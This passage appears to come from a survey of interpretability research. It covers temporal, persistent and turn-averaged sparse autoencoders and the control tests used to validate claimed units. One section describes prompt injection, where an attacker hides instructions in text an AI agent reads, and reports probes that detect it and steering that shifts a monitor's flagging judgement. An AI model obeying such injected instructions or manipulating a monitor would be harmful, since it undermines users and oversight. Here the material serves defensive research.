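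In a separate run on Pythia-160m, a small open model, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrast with a penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens. The accuracy of probes that used five features fell by 0.07 for topic and by 0.10 for context. The features also changed more from token to token than they had with the contrast. The reconstruction error probably kept them from becoming constant, because constant features cannot describe how texts differ.

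### Topic, context and part of speech

For the main tests, Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160m and one of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. They then used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, to train probes that predict three labels for each token: topic (the exam subject), context (which question the token came from), and part of speech (assigned by an automatic tagger).

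In both models, probes on temporal SAEs were clearly more accurate for topic and context than probes on ordinary SAEs, and about as accurate for part of speech. The same pattern appeared on Wikipedia articles and a collection of web pages. Temporal SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones, explaining 94% of the variance in Pythia-160m and 75% in Gemma-2-2B, at most one percentage point less.

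The result for context is close to what the training optimizes directly. Contrastive training makes tokens from the same sequence similar to each other and different from tokens in other sequences, and the probe is then used to predict which sequence a token came from. Topic is a better test, because nothing in the training indicated that two questions on European history belong together.

The two groups of features are only partly separated. Both contained similar amounts of information about part of speech. The high-level features changed less from token to token than those of ordinary SAEs, and the low-level features changed more. Over the whole dictionary, the temporal SAEs were about as smooth as the ordinary ones, so the training mainly sorted slow and fast signals into different features.

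The choice of neighbour determines what counts as high-level, so researchers partly decide the distance over which a feature should last. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a randomly chosen one up to about 25 tokens earlier, accuracy in Pythia-160m rose by 0.11 for context and fell by 0.10 for part of speech.

### Four texts joined end to end

Bhalla and colleagues joined four texts to show how the features behave over a longer stretch: a biology question, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abstract algebra. They plotted the eight most active features of a temporal SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Different features were active in different texts, with abrupt changes near the joins. Within the biology question, activity rose and fell with each answer option. Ordinary SAE features either fluctuated from token to token or stayed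 active across all four texts.

Some of the temporal SAE's features stayed active in later, unrelated texts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this happens because the language model retains earlier context. The SAE's design supports this explanation, because it computes the features at each position from that position's activation vector alone and uses neighbouring tokens only in training. If a feature from the biology question is still active in Darwin's letter, then either Gemma's activations there still contain information about the question or the feature also responds to something in the letter itself.

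They also steered Gemma-2-2B by increasing one feature at a time while it wrote text. Across 30 features, steering with the temporal SAE gave a better balance between coherence and staying on the intended subject than steering with ordinary SAEs. At high strengths, ordinary features often made the model repeat the same tokens. High-level features affected the content over a wider range of strengths. This fits their training, since steering holds a feature at a high value throughout a passage.

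### How long a signal outlasts its trigger

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, object that both 2025 methods decide in advance which part of the code should last. Before proposing their own method, they measured how long the signals of ordinary SAE features persist. Let p be the component of the activation vector along a feature's direction. They defined persistence after τ tokens as

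R(τ) = (mean of p, τ tokens after the feature was active − overall mean of p) / (mean of p when it is active − overall mean of p)

If p averages 1 over all text, 5 where the feature is active, and 2 at a distance of 32 tokens, then R(32) is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.25.

Some persistence is expected within a sentence, so Luo and colleagues built a control text from intact sentences taken from different documents, which left it with no continuous subject. R(τ) fell roughly as τ to the power −0.32 in real documents and as τ to the power −0.87 to −0.92 in the shuffled text. At these rates, R(64) is about 26% of R(1) in real documents, but only 2% to 3% in the shuffled text.

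The control shows that persistence depends on a continuous document, which could produce it in two ways. The model may carry a signal forward from the first mention of a subject, or the document may mention the subject again. An article about cheese contains the word many times, so a feature for cheese will often be active again 64 tokens later. Shuffling the sentences removes both causes. To separate them, one could put the same unrelated passage after a sentence about cheese and after a sentence about tax, then compare the activations in that passage. The leakage across the joins in the spliced text suggests that the model does carry a signal forward, but this is a single example.

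In a second test, past activity helped only slightly. The researchers used a feature's earlier activation to correct the SAE's reconstruction of a later vector. When the later vector was one token away, this removed 0.89% or 0.61% of the error in Pythia-160m, depending on the type of SAE, and about 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Activations from shuffled text removed none. Earlier text does contain information that an ordinary SAE misses, but an earlier activation of the same feature recovers very little of it.

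### Features with their own timescales

In a persistent SAE, each feature has a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

The activation a_t comes from the current token, as in an ordinary SAE, and training sets a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the states instead of the values of a_t. Training therefore raises λ when a feature's earlier activations help with reconstruction and lowers it when they don't. The table shows the state of a feature whose activation is 10 at one token and zero afterwards.

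| Tokens since the activation | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

A slow feature hardly responds to a single activation, but repeated activations add up. With a λ of 0.9 and an activation of 10 at every token, its state reaches 6.5 after ten tokens.

Training on activations from Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B produced mostly fast features and a small number of slow ones, with reconstruction about as good as that of ordinary SAEs. Luo and colleagues class the 1% of features with the highest λ as slow (164 of 16,384). Examples of slow features include weather and climate, ethnic discrimination, and cosmology. Fast ones include the phrase "U.S. Pat. No." and the word "In" at the start of a sentence. Fast features were active more often than expected at nouns, and slow ones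 at punctuation and conjunctions. The slow features' activity at punctuation fits with the use of sentence ends in the experiments on stories.

The researchers tested whether the slow states follow the subject by joining equal-length segments from exam questions in five subjects and training a probe to identify the current subject at each token. They varied how many features the probe could use. Choosing the slowest features first worked almost as well as choosing features using the subject labels, while choosing the fastest first or choosing at random worked much worse. Training the probe still required labels, but selecting the useful features by λ did not.

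Averaging over time probably explains part of this success, because a state combines evidence from several tokens, while the ordinary SAEs in the comparison supplied the activations of one token at a time. Smoothing the ordinary features by the same amount before training the probe would show how much the learned timescales add.

The smoothness of the slow states is also partly built in, as Luo and colleagues point out, because the factor 1 − λ shrinks every change. Before smoothing, the slow features' activations in Gemma-2-2B were less smooth than those of the ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.263 against 0.14 to 0.15 on a measure where lower means smoother. The slow states scored 0.034.

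The slow features also do not retain their state for long by themselves. Among the examples in the paper, the highest λ is 0.918 for Gemma-2-2B, which halves a state in about eight tokens, and 0.703 for Pythia-160m, which halves it in about two. Such a feature can therefore track a subject for a hundred tokens only if it is reactivated repeatedly.

This affects how to read another experiment, on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Luo and colleagues replayed records of agents through Gemma-2-2B and trained probes to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted text. Ordinary SAEs and fast features worked best there, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. The slow features retained a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later. With a λ of 0.918, less than a trillionth of a state remains after that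 many tokens, and even with the maximum of 0.999 only 70% does. Unless the relevant features have a λ near the maximum, the signal must come mostly from renewed activity, which reflects what Gemma's own activations have retained. Luo and colleagues mention both sources but do not measure how much each contributes.

They also tested whether Gemma-2-2B uses the signal. They asked the model whether the record should be flagged, and changed its activation vector at the last token of the question. Moving the vector along a direction built from slow features shifted the answer towards "yes", and did so more than directions from the other SAEs at every distance tested. The agents had already acted, so the experiment concerns the monitor's judgement, not the agents' behaviour.

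### One vector for a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use a simpler method. They average the activation vectors of all the tokens in a conversation turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an ordinary SAE on these averages. The SAE then describes each turn with the same number of features, regardless of the turn's length.

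Averaging acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps what changes slowly and removes what changes quickly. The table shows a turn of four tokens in a layer with four neurons.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 6 | −5 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has nearly the same value throughout, as a neuron for the topic might, and the mean preserves that value. Neuron 2 varies with the individual words, and its values cancel in the mean. Neuron 3 responds to only one token, so its mean is 2 in this short turn but would be 0.04 in a turn of 200 tokens. Neuron 4 changes halfway, as it might if the assistant first refused a request and then complied. The mean also removes this change, which may be the most important thing about the turn.

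Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using about 1.6 million turns from real conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features, of which 128 were active on average. They also trained a *nested* SAE, in which half the features are trained to reconstruct the turn averages and all of them together to reconstruct single tokens. The *decoupled* version uses two separate SAEs, one for the average and one for each token's difference from it. The table gives the reconstruction error, divided by the mean squared length of the original vectors.

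| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested (equal halves) | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE does worse on single tokens than an SAE that always returned zeros, which would have an error of 1. The per-token SAE also does badly on averages, which are unlike any vector in its training data. The nested SAE comes close to the best result on both single tokens and averages, so one dictionary can serve both purposes.

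### What the turn features describe

In one example, the assistant wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. A turn-averaged feature for this reply was described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The per-token SAE had features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, so they also ran comparisons on 2,000 turns, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged lists of feature descriptions. For per-token SAEs, the lists described the features with the highest single activation or the highest total activation in the turn.

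| Features | Correct match among ten texts | Comparisons won for complete description |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Per-token, highest single activation | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, highest total | 87.0% | 60.2% |

The two tests give opposite rankings because they measure different things. In the first, a rare word is often enough to pick out the right text from ten, and averaging removes rare words. In the second, the judge chose whichever of two lists more completely covered a 24-part summary of the turn's topic, tone, structure and purpose.

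The second test depends heavily on the judge. In a check with four settings, the turn-averaged features won between 49.1% and 83.1% of comparisons. The lowest figure, which is no better than chance, came from the same Sonnet model when the researchers supplied the beginning of its answer. The turn-averaged features also scored highest on a measure without a judge, based on the similarity between descriptions and summaries, but by a small margin (0.663, compared with 0.617 to 0.658 for the other lists).

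The descriptions were also based on different evidence. For a turn-averaged feature, the describing model received whole turns, each with one activation value. For a per-token feature, it received texts with individual tokens marked. Descriptions based on whole turns will tend to be about topic and style, regardless of what the feature responds to. Describing both kinds of feature from unmarked turns would make the comparison fairer.

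### Tracing effects from turn to turn

Turn features also make it easier to map how one part of a conversation influences another. In an *attribution graph*, each node is an active feature and each line estimates how strongly one feature affects another in a later layer. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a four-layer graph has about 128,000 possible nodes with per-token features and about 5,000 with turn features.

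Der and colleagues checked the estimates with 36,000 interventions. In each of 300 conversations, they took the 40 strongest connections for each of three types of SAE. For each connection, they pushed the activations slightly along the first feature's direction throughout its turn and measured the change in the second feature. The second feature rose or fell as estimated in nearly every case. The size of the change also correlated with the estimate, though less closely for turn-averaged features than for the others, and less closely in longer conversations.

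The interventions agree with the estimates in direction, but they do not show that the features are the right units. For turn-averaged features, the estimate is the first feature's activation multiplied by the average effect of a small push. Because an activation cannot be negative, the estimate and the measured effect must have the same sign whenever the effects of small pushes are proportional to their size. The interventions confirm that this approximation holds.

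In another test, the researchers gave the model a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and treated each paragraph as a turn. They then asked eight questions that each called for one of the instructions. For all eight, the relevant paragraph's share of the influence on the answer was higher than with a neutral question, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Per-token features gave nearly the same increases, so averaging made the graph smaller but didn't make the relevant paragraph easier to identify.

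### Given boundaries and visible ones

The four methods differ in how much they reveal about where a unit begins and ends.

| Method | Boundaries that researchers supplied | How a change appears | Step that outputs boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues | Event boundaries, for testing only | Similarity between tokens drops | Separate clustering program |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Joins between texts, for the demonstration | Features switch on or off | None |
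| Luo and colleagues | Joins between exam questions, for testing | States fade and others build up | None |
| Der and colleagues | Start and end of every turn, in training too | Not visible within a turn | None |

Turn averaging needs span boundaries to be set in advance. Chat software already marks the turns, but the subject may change at other points. The method can be applied to spans of any length. Der and colleagues applied it to documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, treating each as a single span, and found plausible features for their subjects. If such a document should have been split into several units, the result would not show it.

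The other three methods need no boundaries in training, and a person can often tell from a plot of their features where a passage ends. Lubana and colleagues came closest to discovering boundaries automatically. They ran a standard clustering program on the predictable codes of simple children's stories, and the clusters appeared to match events. When they used ordinary SAE features, the clusters instead grouped identical or related words from all over the story. But they ran the program after the analysis, not as part of the method, and judged the match by inspection. The erasure algorithm and the H-Net have their own rules for placing word boundaries, but none of these four methods has its own rule for placing boundaries.

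A test of boundary detection would be easy to add. A researcher could mark a boundary wherever the similarity between the codes before and after a position falls below a threshold, then calculate precision and recall against known event boundaries. The researcher should also run the same procedure on the raw activation vectors, to show whether the new features help at all. Spliced texts would be too easy, since the change from Darwin's letter to *Animal Farm* is much sharper than the change from one event to the next in a story.

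Slow features also make boundaries harder to place. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 throughout a passage on biology, and another has an activation of 10 throughout the algebra passage that follows. In a persistent SAE with a λ of 0.9 for both features, the algebra feature's state overtakes the biology feature's state only at the seventh token of the new passage. With a λ of 0.99, this takes 69 tokens, so a 50-token passage would end before it happened.

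## The tests a claimed unit should pass

Researchers can run the same tests on chunks, clusters and SAE features once they decide when a unit counts as present and how to insert or remove it. The table gives a workable choice for each.

| | Chunk (population averaging) | Cluster (unsupervised chunk discovery) | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present if | the activation vector lies inside the ball | its entry is the nearest in angle | its strength exceeds a threshold |
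| Score | closeness to the centre | cosine with the entry | strength |
| To insert it | set the chunk's neurons to their means at the concept | turn the vector towards the entry | raise the strength |
| To remove it | set those neurons to their averages over ordinary text | subtract the component along the entry | set the strength to zero |

A unit found by discrete sequence chunking counts as present wherever one of its strings of cluster numbers occurs, and researchers can insert it using the stored cluster centres.

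### Detecting a rare concept

Suppose a detector catches 95% of a concept's real occurrences and wrongly flags 5% of all other tokens. Its usefulness depends on how common the concept is, as the figures for a text of 100,000 tokens show.

| Frequency of the concept | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
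| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

Most words and concepts are rarer than one token in a hundred. Even at a frequency of 1%, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its alarms to be correct. A detector that raises no false alarms on a 300-token test passage could still have a false positive rate as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tokens without a false alarm.

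F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also depends on frequency. The same detector scores 0.95 if half the test examples contain the concept and 0.28 if 1% do. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, had to compare SAE features for topics of very different frequency. They calculated F1 as if every topic had the same frequency f₀, by multiplying the number of false alarms by

f (1 − f₀) / (f₀ (1 − f))

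where f is the topic's actual frequency in the test data. For a test set that is half positive, an f₀ of 1% multiplies the false alarms by 99 and gives 0.28 again. The correction cannot make up for missing data. With few positive examples the score fluctuates a great deal, so Jørgensen and Hansen left out topics with fewer than 50.

The new text should also differ in kind from the text used to find the unit. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the collection of texts researchers used to identify it.

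### Simpler ways to do the same job

A unit should detect its concept at least as well as simpler methods that use the same labels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such comparisons. (The first author is Zhengxuan Wu, not Shuchen Wu of the chunking papers.) It covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer sampled from machine-written descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that express it, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as texts without it. The training set for each concept had 144 texts, half of them with the concept, and the test set had about 72. The test set also included *hard negatives*, which use a related word in a different sense, like the photographer's "cheese".

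One of the simplest competitors was the *difference in means*. It takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept, subtracts the average of texts without it, and scores a new vector by its dot product with the difference. If a neuron averages 5.2 with the concept and 5.0 without it, its weight is 0.2, whereas population averaging uses only the 5.2.

To test steering, the researchers altered the model's activations at 14 strengths while it answered ten instructions per concept. A language model gave every answer three separate grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to measure the result.

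The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a method gives a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
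| SAE feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |

AUROC does not change with a concept's frequency, so it can hide false alarms. Wu, Arora and colleagues therefore added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, and calculated F1. The ranking of the methods hardly changed.

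Using the labels to choose the SAE feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the SAEs' deficit therefore came from poorly fitting feature descriptions rather than a lack of suitable features. But word counts, which do not use the model's activations, did about as well. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents more than vocabulary, and the test with food stories has the same weakness.

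Good detection does not guarantee good steering either. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method but was among the worst at steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labelled the features of Gemma-2-9B with topic tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each site. With tags from several of the sites, steering with these features came close to the AxBench score for LoRA but remained below the score for prompting. The result held in a layer they had not used to tune their method.

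AxBench required a feature for every concept on a given list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could choose concepts that had a good feature. Scores for prompting also rose with the new labels, possibly because the tags were simpler. The 2026 result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE has such a feature for every concept a researcher might name.

Tests of a chunk should report the difference in means alongside a linear probe and, for concepts broader than one word, a word-count classifier. Tests of a graft should compare it with prompting.

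### Random labels

A flexible method can learn almost any labelling, including a meaningless one. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a *control task* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, like the invented tags proposed for testing clusters on *Emma*. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones its *selectivity*. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

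| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the large network learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

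A researcher could check a chunk learned for a real category by learning another for an invented category, such as "cheese", "Tuesday" and "run", and testing it on new occurrences of those words. If the invented category can be detected as well as a real one of the same size, then detecting the real category doesn't show that the network groups its members together. For clusters and SAE features, the researcher would look for the cluster or feature that best matches the invented category.

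Position can be a shortcut, as word identity can. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Units found at the ends of sentences or turns need a similar control, since the last sentence of a story differs from the first in many ways besides its place in a schema.

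A poor result on a control task can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags. This made it the least selective probe by this measure, although it was the most selective in the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations cannot contain information about random labels. If each word always has the same random tag, a vector that identifies the word also determines the tag. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on both the activations and the probe.

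### Random networks

Another control applies the same method to an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features per SAE and tested whether it could use each description to recognise the tokens where the feature was active.

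In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and earlier research on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Features with a clear description can therefore appear without learning, as long as the same token always gives the same input. This matches the weak reading of the reflection hypothesis and the behaviour of untrained recurrent networks.

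Trained networks did differ from random ones in their later layers, where features were active on a wider range of tokens than in earlier layers. In random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A unit that responds to many different words with a shared meaning is therefore much better evidence of learning than one that merely has an accurate description.

A researcher could run population averaging on a copy of LLaMA-3 that keeps the stored token vectors but has random weights everywhere else. The method might well detect "cheese" in this copy. If it also detected a story schema, it would have to be using traces of particular words.

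### Random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs with the *decoder*, which holds the dictionary's directions, frozen at its random starting values. In others, they froze the *encoder*, whose weights largely determine where each feature is active.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
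|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detection of a concept with one feature (accuracy) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The figures come from Gemma-2-2B. The first row uses one type of SAE, and the other two rows use a different type. Training the directions gave no advantage in single-feature detection. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. The full SAEs explained clearly more variance and did clearly better at editing.

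Most of this lead disappeared in a milder version of the control, which let the decoder's directions change during training but kept each at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance and edited facts as well as full ones. But this limit leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can stay within it and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The milder control therefore shows that SAEs can do well without moving far from their starting point, but not that random directions are good enough.

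For unsupervised chunk discovery, a dictionary of random directions would be too weak a control, because activation vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. A fairer control would build the dictionary from 2,000 activation vectors picked at random from the same text. The trained clusters should match grammar better than the groups around those vectors.

### Changing the output and being part of the mechanism

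An intervention can show that a network responds to a change in its activity. To show that the network normally uses a unit, an intervention must make a change that resembles something the network does by itself, and removing the unit must damage behaviour that depends on the concept. A unit can produce an effect when inserted even if the network doesn't need it, so inserting and removing a unit can give different results. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues for tests by removal because changing a few features may be enough to steer a model even if a concept is spread over many. Removing the same few would leave the rest of the concept in place.

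How to remove a unit depends on its kind. An SAE feature can be set to zero, which is its normal value, since nearly all features are inactive at any one position. For a neuron, the average over ordinary text is usually better than zero, but it can be a value the neuron never takes, as when the neuron is always close to either 3 or −3. Copying the neurons' values from a randomly chosen position in another text avoids this problem, because the neurons did have those values together.

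Removing random sets of neurons provides a comparison for whatever damage remains. These sets should match the chunk both in number of neurons and in how far removing them moves the activation vector. Setting 1,000 neurons with values around 5 to zero moves the vector by about 158, while doing the same to 1,000 neurons with values around 0.5 moves it by only about 16. If removing the chunk lowers the probability of "cheese" more than removing any of 99 such sets, the probability of this happening by chance is 1%.

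The effect should also be specific. SAEBench includes a test called RAVEL, in which researchers transfer the values of some SAE features from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often other attributes stay the same. Researchers could similarly test whether a graft of "cheese" makes the model write about cheese without changing the language of its answer or the facts it gives about other subjects.

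SAEs never reconstruct an activation vector perfectly. If researchers replace the vector with an edited reconstruction, the reconstruction error affects the output along with the edit. Karvonen and colleagues usually add the original error back so that only the chosen features differ.

Even a clean and specific change may push a unit outside the range in which the network normally operates. One way to avoid this is to measure how much the unit varies in ordinary text and keep artificial changes within that range. If the model's probability of "cheese" rises with the unit's natural strength, and artificial changes within the same range raise it by a similar amount, the unit probably plays a part in ordinary processing. An effect that appears only at ten times the natural strength is weak evidence of this.

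### The subspace illusion

An intervention can succeed through a mechanism the network never uses, even when every altered neuron has a normal value. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, 1 at "cheese" and −1 everywhere else. The next layer responds only to the first minus the second, and predicts "cheese" if the difference is positive. Without intervention, the difference is always zero, so the network does not use these neurons to predict "cheese". But changing only the first neuron from −1 to 1 would make it predict "cheese".

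Now suppose a researcher changes only the first neuron from −1 to 1 at an ordinary word. The difference becomes 2, and the network predicts "cheese". The neuron tracks the concept and changing it has the expected effect, so it appears to be the network's own unit for cheese.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains such results as a combination of two directions in activation space. The *disconnected* direction varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, while the *dormant* direction could affect the output but hardly varies in normal use. In the example, the sum of the neurons is disconnected and the difference is dormant, so changing the first neuron alone changes both. The illusion can also occur with a larger set of directions, because the set can contain such a combination along with many directions that stay nearly constant.

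In the example, grafting both neurons together reveals the illusion, because the difference stays at zero and the graft has no effect. Population averaging would keep both neurons, since they are perfectly steady at the word. A researcher who grafts smaller and smaller parts of a chunk to find the one responsible risks this illusion, because doing so can separate neurons that always vary together. For an SAE feature or a cluster entry, a researcher can split its direction into a part that varies in ordinary text and a part that hardly does, then insert each separately. The effect should come mostly from the part that varies.

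This check can also reject a real unit. A network might need two signals at once before it predicts "cheese", so inserting either one alone would fail even though the network uses both. Testing removal as well helps. If the network relies on the signals, removing them where "cheese" occurs naturally should lower the word's probability, but removing an unused combination should not, provided the replacement values come from real text.

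### How much the units account for

A unit can pass all these tests and still belong to a set that describes only a small part of what the network does. Researchers often measure coverage as the share of variance that the units explain. A more practical measure is *loss recovered*, which SAEBench defines as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is the error after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation vectors of one layer, and H₀ is the error after zeros replace them. If H = 3.0, H* = 3.3 and H₀ = 12, the SAE recovers 97% of the loss. Replacing the vectors with their average usually raises the error less than replacing them with zeros. If the average gave an error of 7, the same SAE would recover only 93%. The percentage can therefore be high largely because replacing the vectors with zeros causes such a large error.

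The same measure works for clusters. One can replace every activation vector with its component along the nearest entry and see how much worse the model predicts. Coverage is informative only if the set is small enough to be useful, since a set with one entry per vector would score perfectly without explaining anything.

A method can account for most of the activity and still miss most of the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used artificial data with more realistic structure and found that one type of SAE improved its reconstruction by fitting noise,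 without learning the true features. Artificial data would also suit the chunking methods, because it would show which of the known patterns each method misses.

### Whether a second run finds the same units

SAE training and clustering both start from random values. If a second run on the same text gives different units, at least some of them reflect the starting values rather than the network. Korznikov and colleagues list this sensitivity among the known weaknesses of SAEs and cite a paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title states that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

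Comparing two runs requires matching their units, because the numbering is arbitrary. For cluster entries and SAE features, one can pair each unit from the first run with one from the second to maximize the total cosine similarity. For discrete sequence chunking, comparing the text segments that the units cover is easier. Units can fail to match even if neither run is wrong. For example, one run may have a single unit for dairy products where the other has separate units for milk and cheese, so it is worth checking whether combining units restores the match.

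Population averaging has no random starting point, but its results depend on the text. Suppose two essays each give a chunk of 1,000 neurons for "cheese" in a layer of 4,096. Two random sets of that size would share about 244 neurons. Even an overlap of 600 might not show that the chunks are specific to "cheese", because neurons that are steady at every word will be in both. The overlap should therefore exceed both 244 and the overlap between one essay's "cheese" chunk and the other's "people" chunk.

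### When the measures disagree

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, and no type was best on all eight. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading types but did best on several measures of how well features detect and separate concepts.

Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and features that were easier to describe, but in most dictionary types they also increased *feature absorption*. For example, a feature for words that start with S may be active on 95% of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5%, because features for those words activate instead. The description "words starting with S" would look accurate but be wrong for the other 5%. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

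Some of the disagreement comes from the measures themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, a suite he had helped to create. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. In one test, *targeted probe perturbation*, researchers remove the features most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. A newer test of concept detection, based on 113 data sets instead of five, needed a difference of only 0.008.

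Targeted probe perturbation and a related test, *spurious correlation removal*, had a more basic fault. With 500 features removed, SAEs scored lower on both tests the longer they trained. Part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs came from these two tests, though these SAEs also did well on others.

Chanin also compared how the measures rank SAEs. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four SAEs with very different designs, but 0.08, close to no agreement, for four variants of the same design. The choice of measure can therefore determine which of two similar extraction methods appears better. Researchers comparing such methods should name the measure in advance, repeat the measurement with several seeds, and report only differences larger than the variation between runs.
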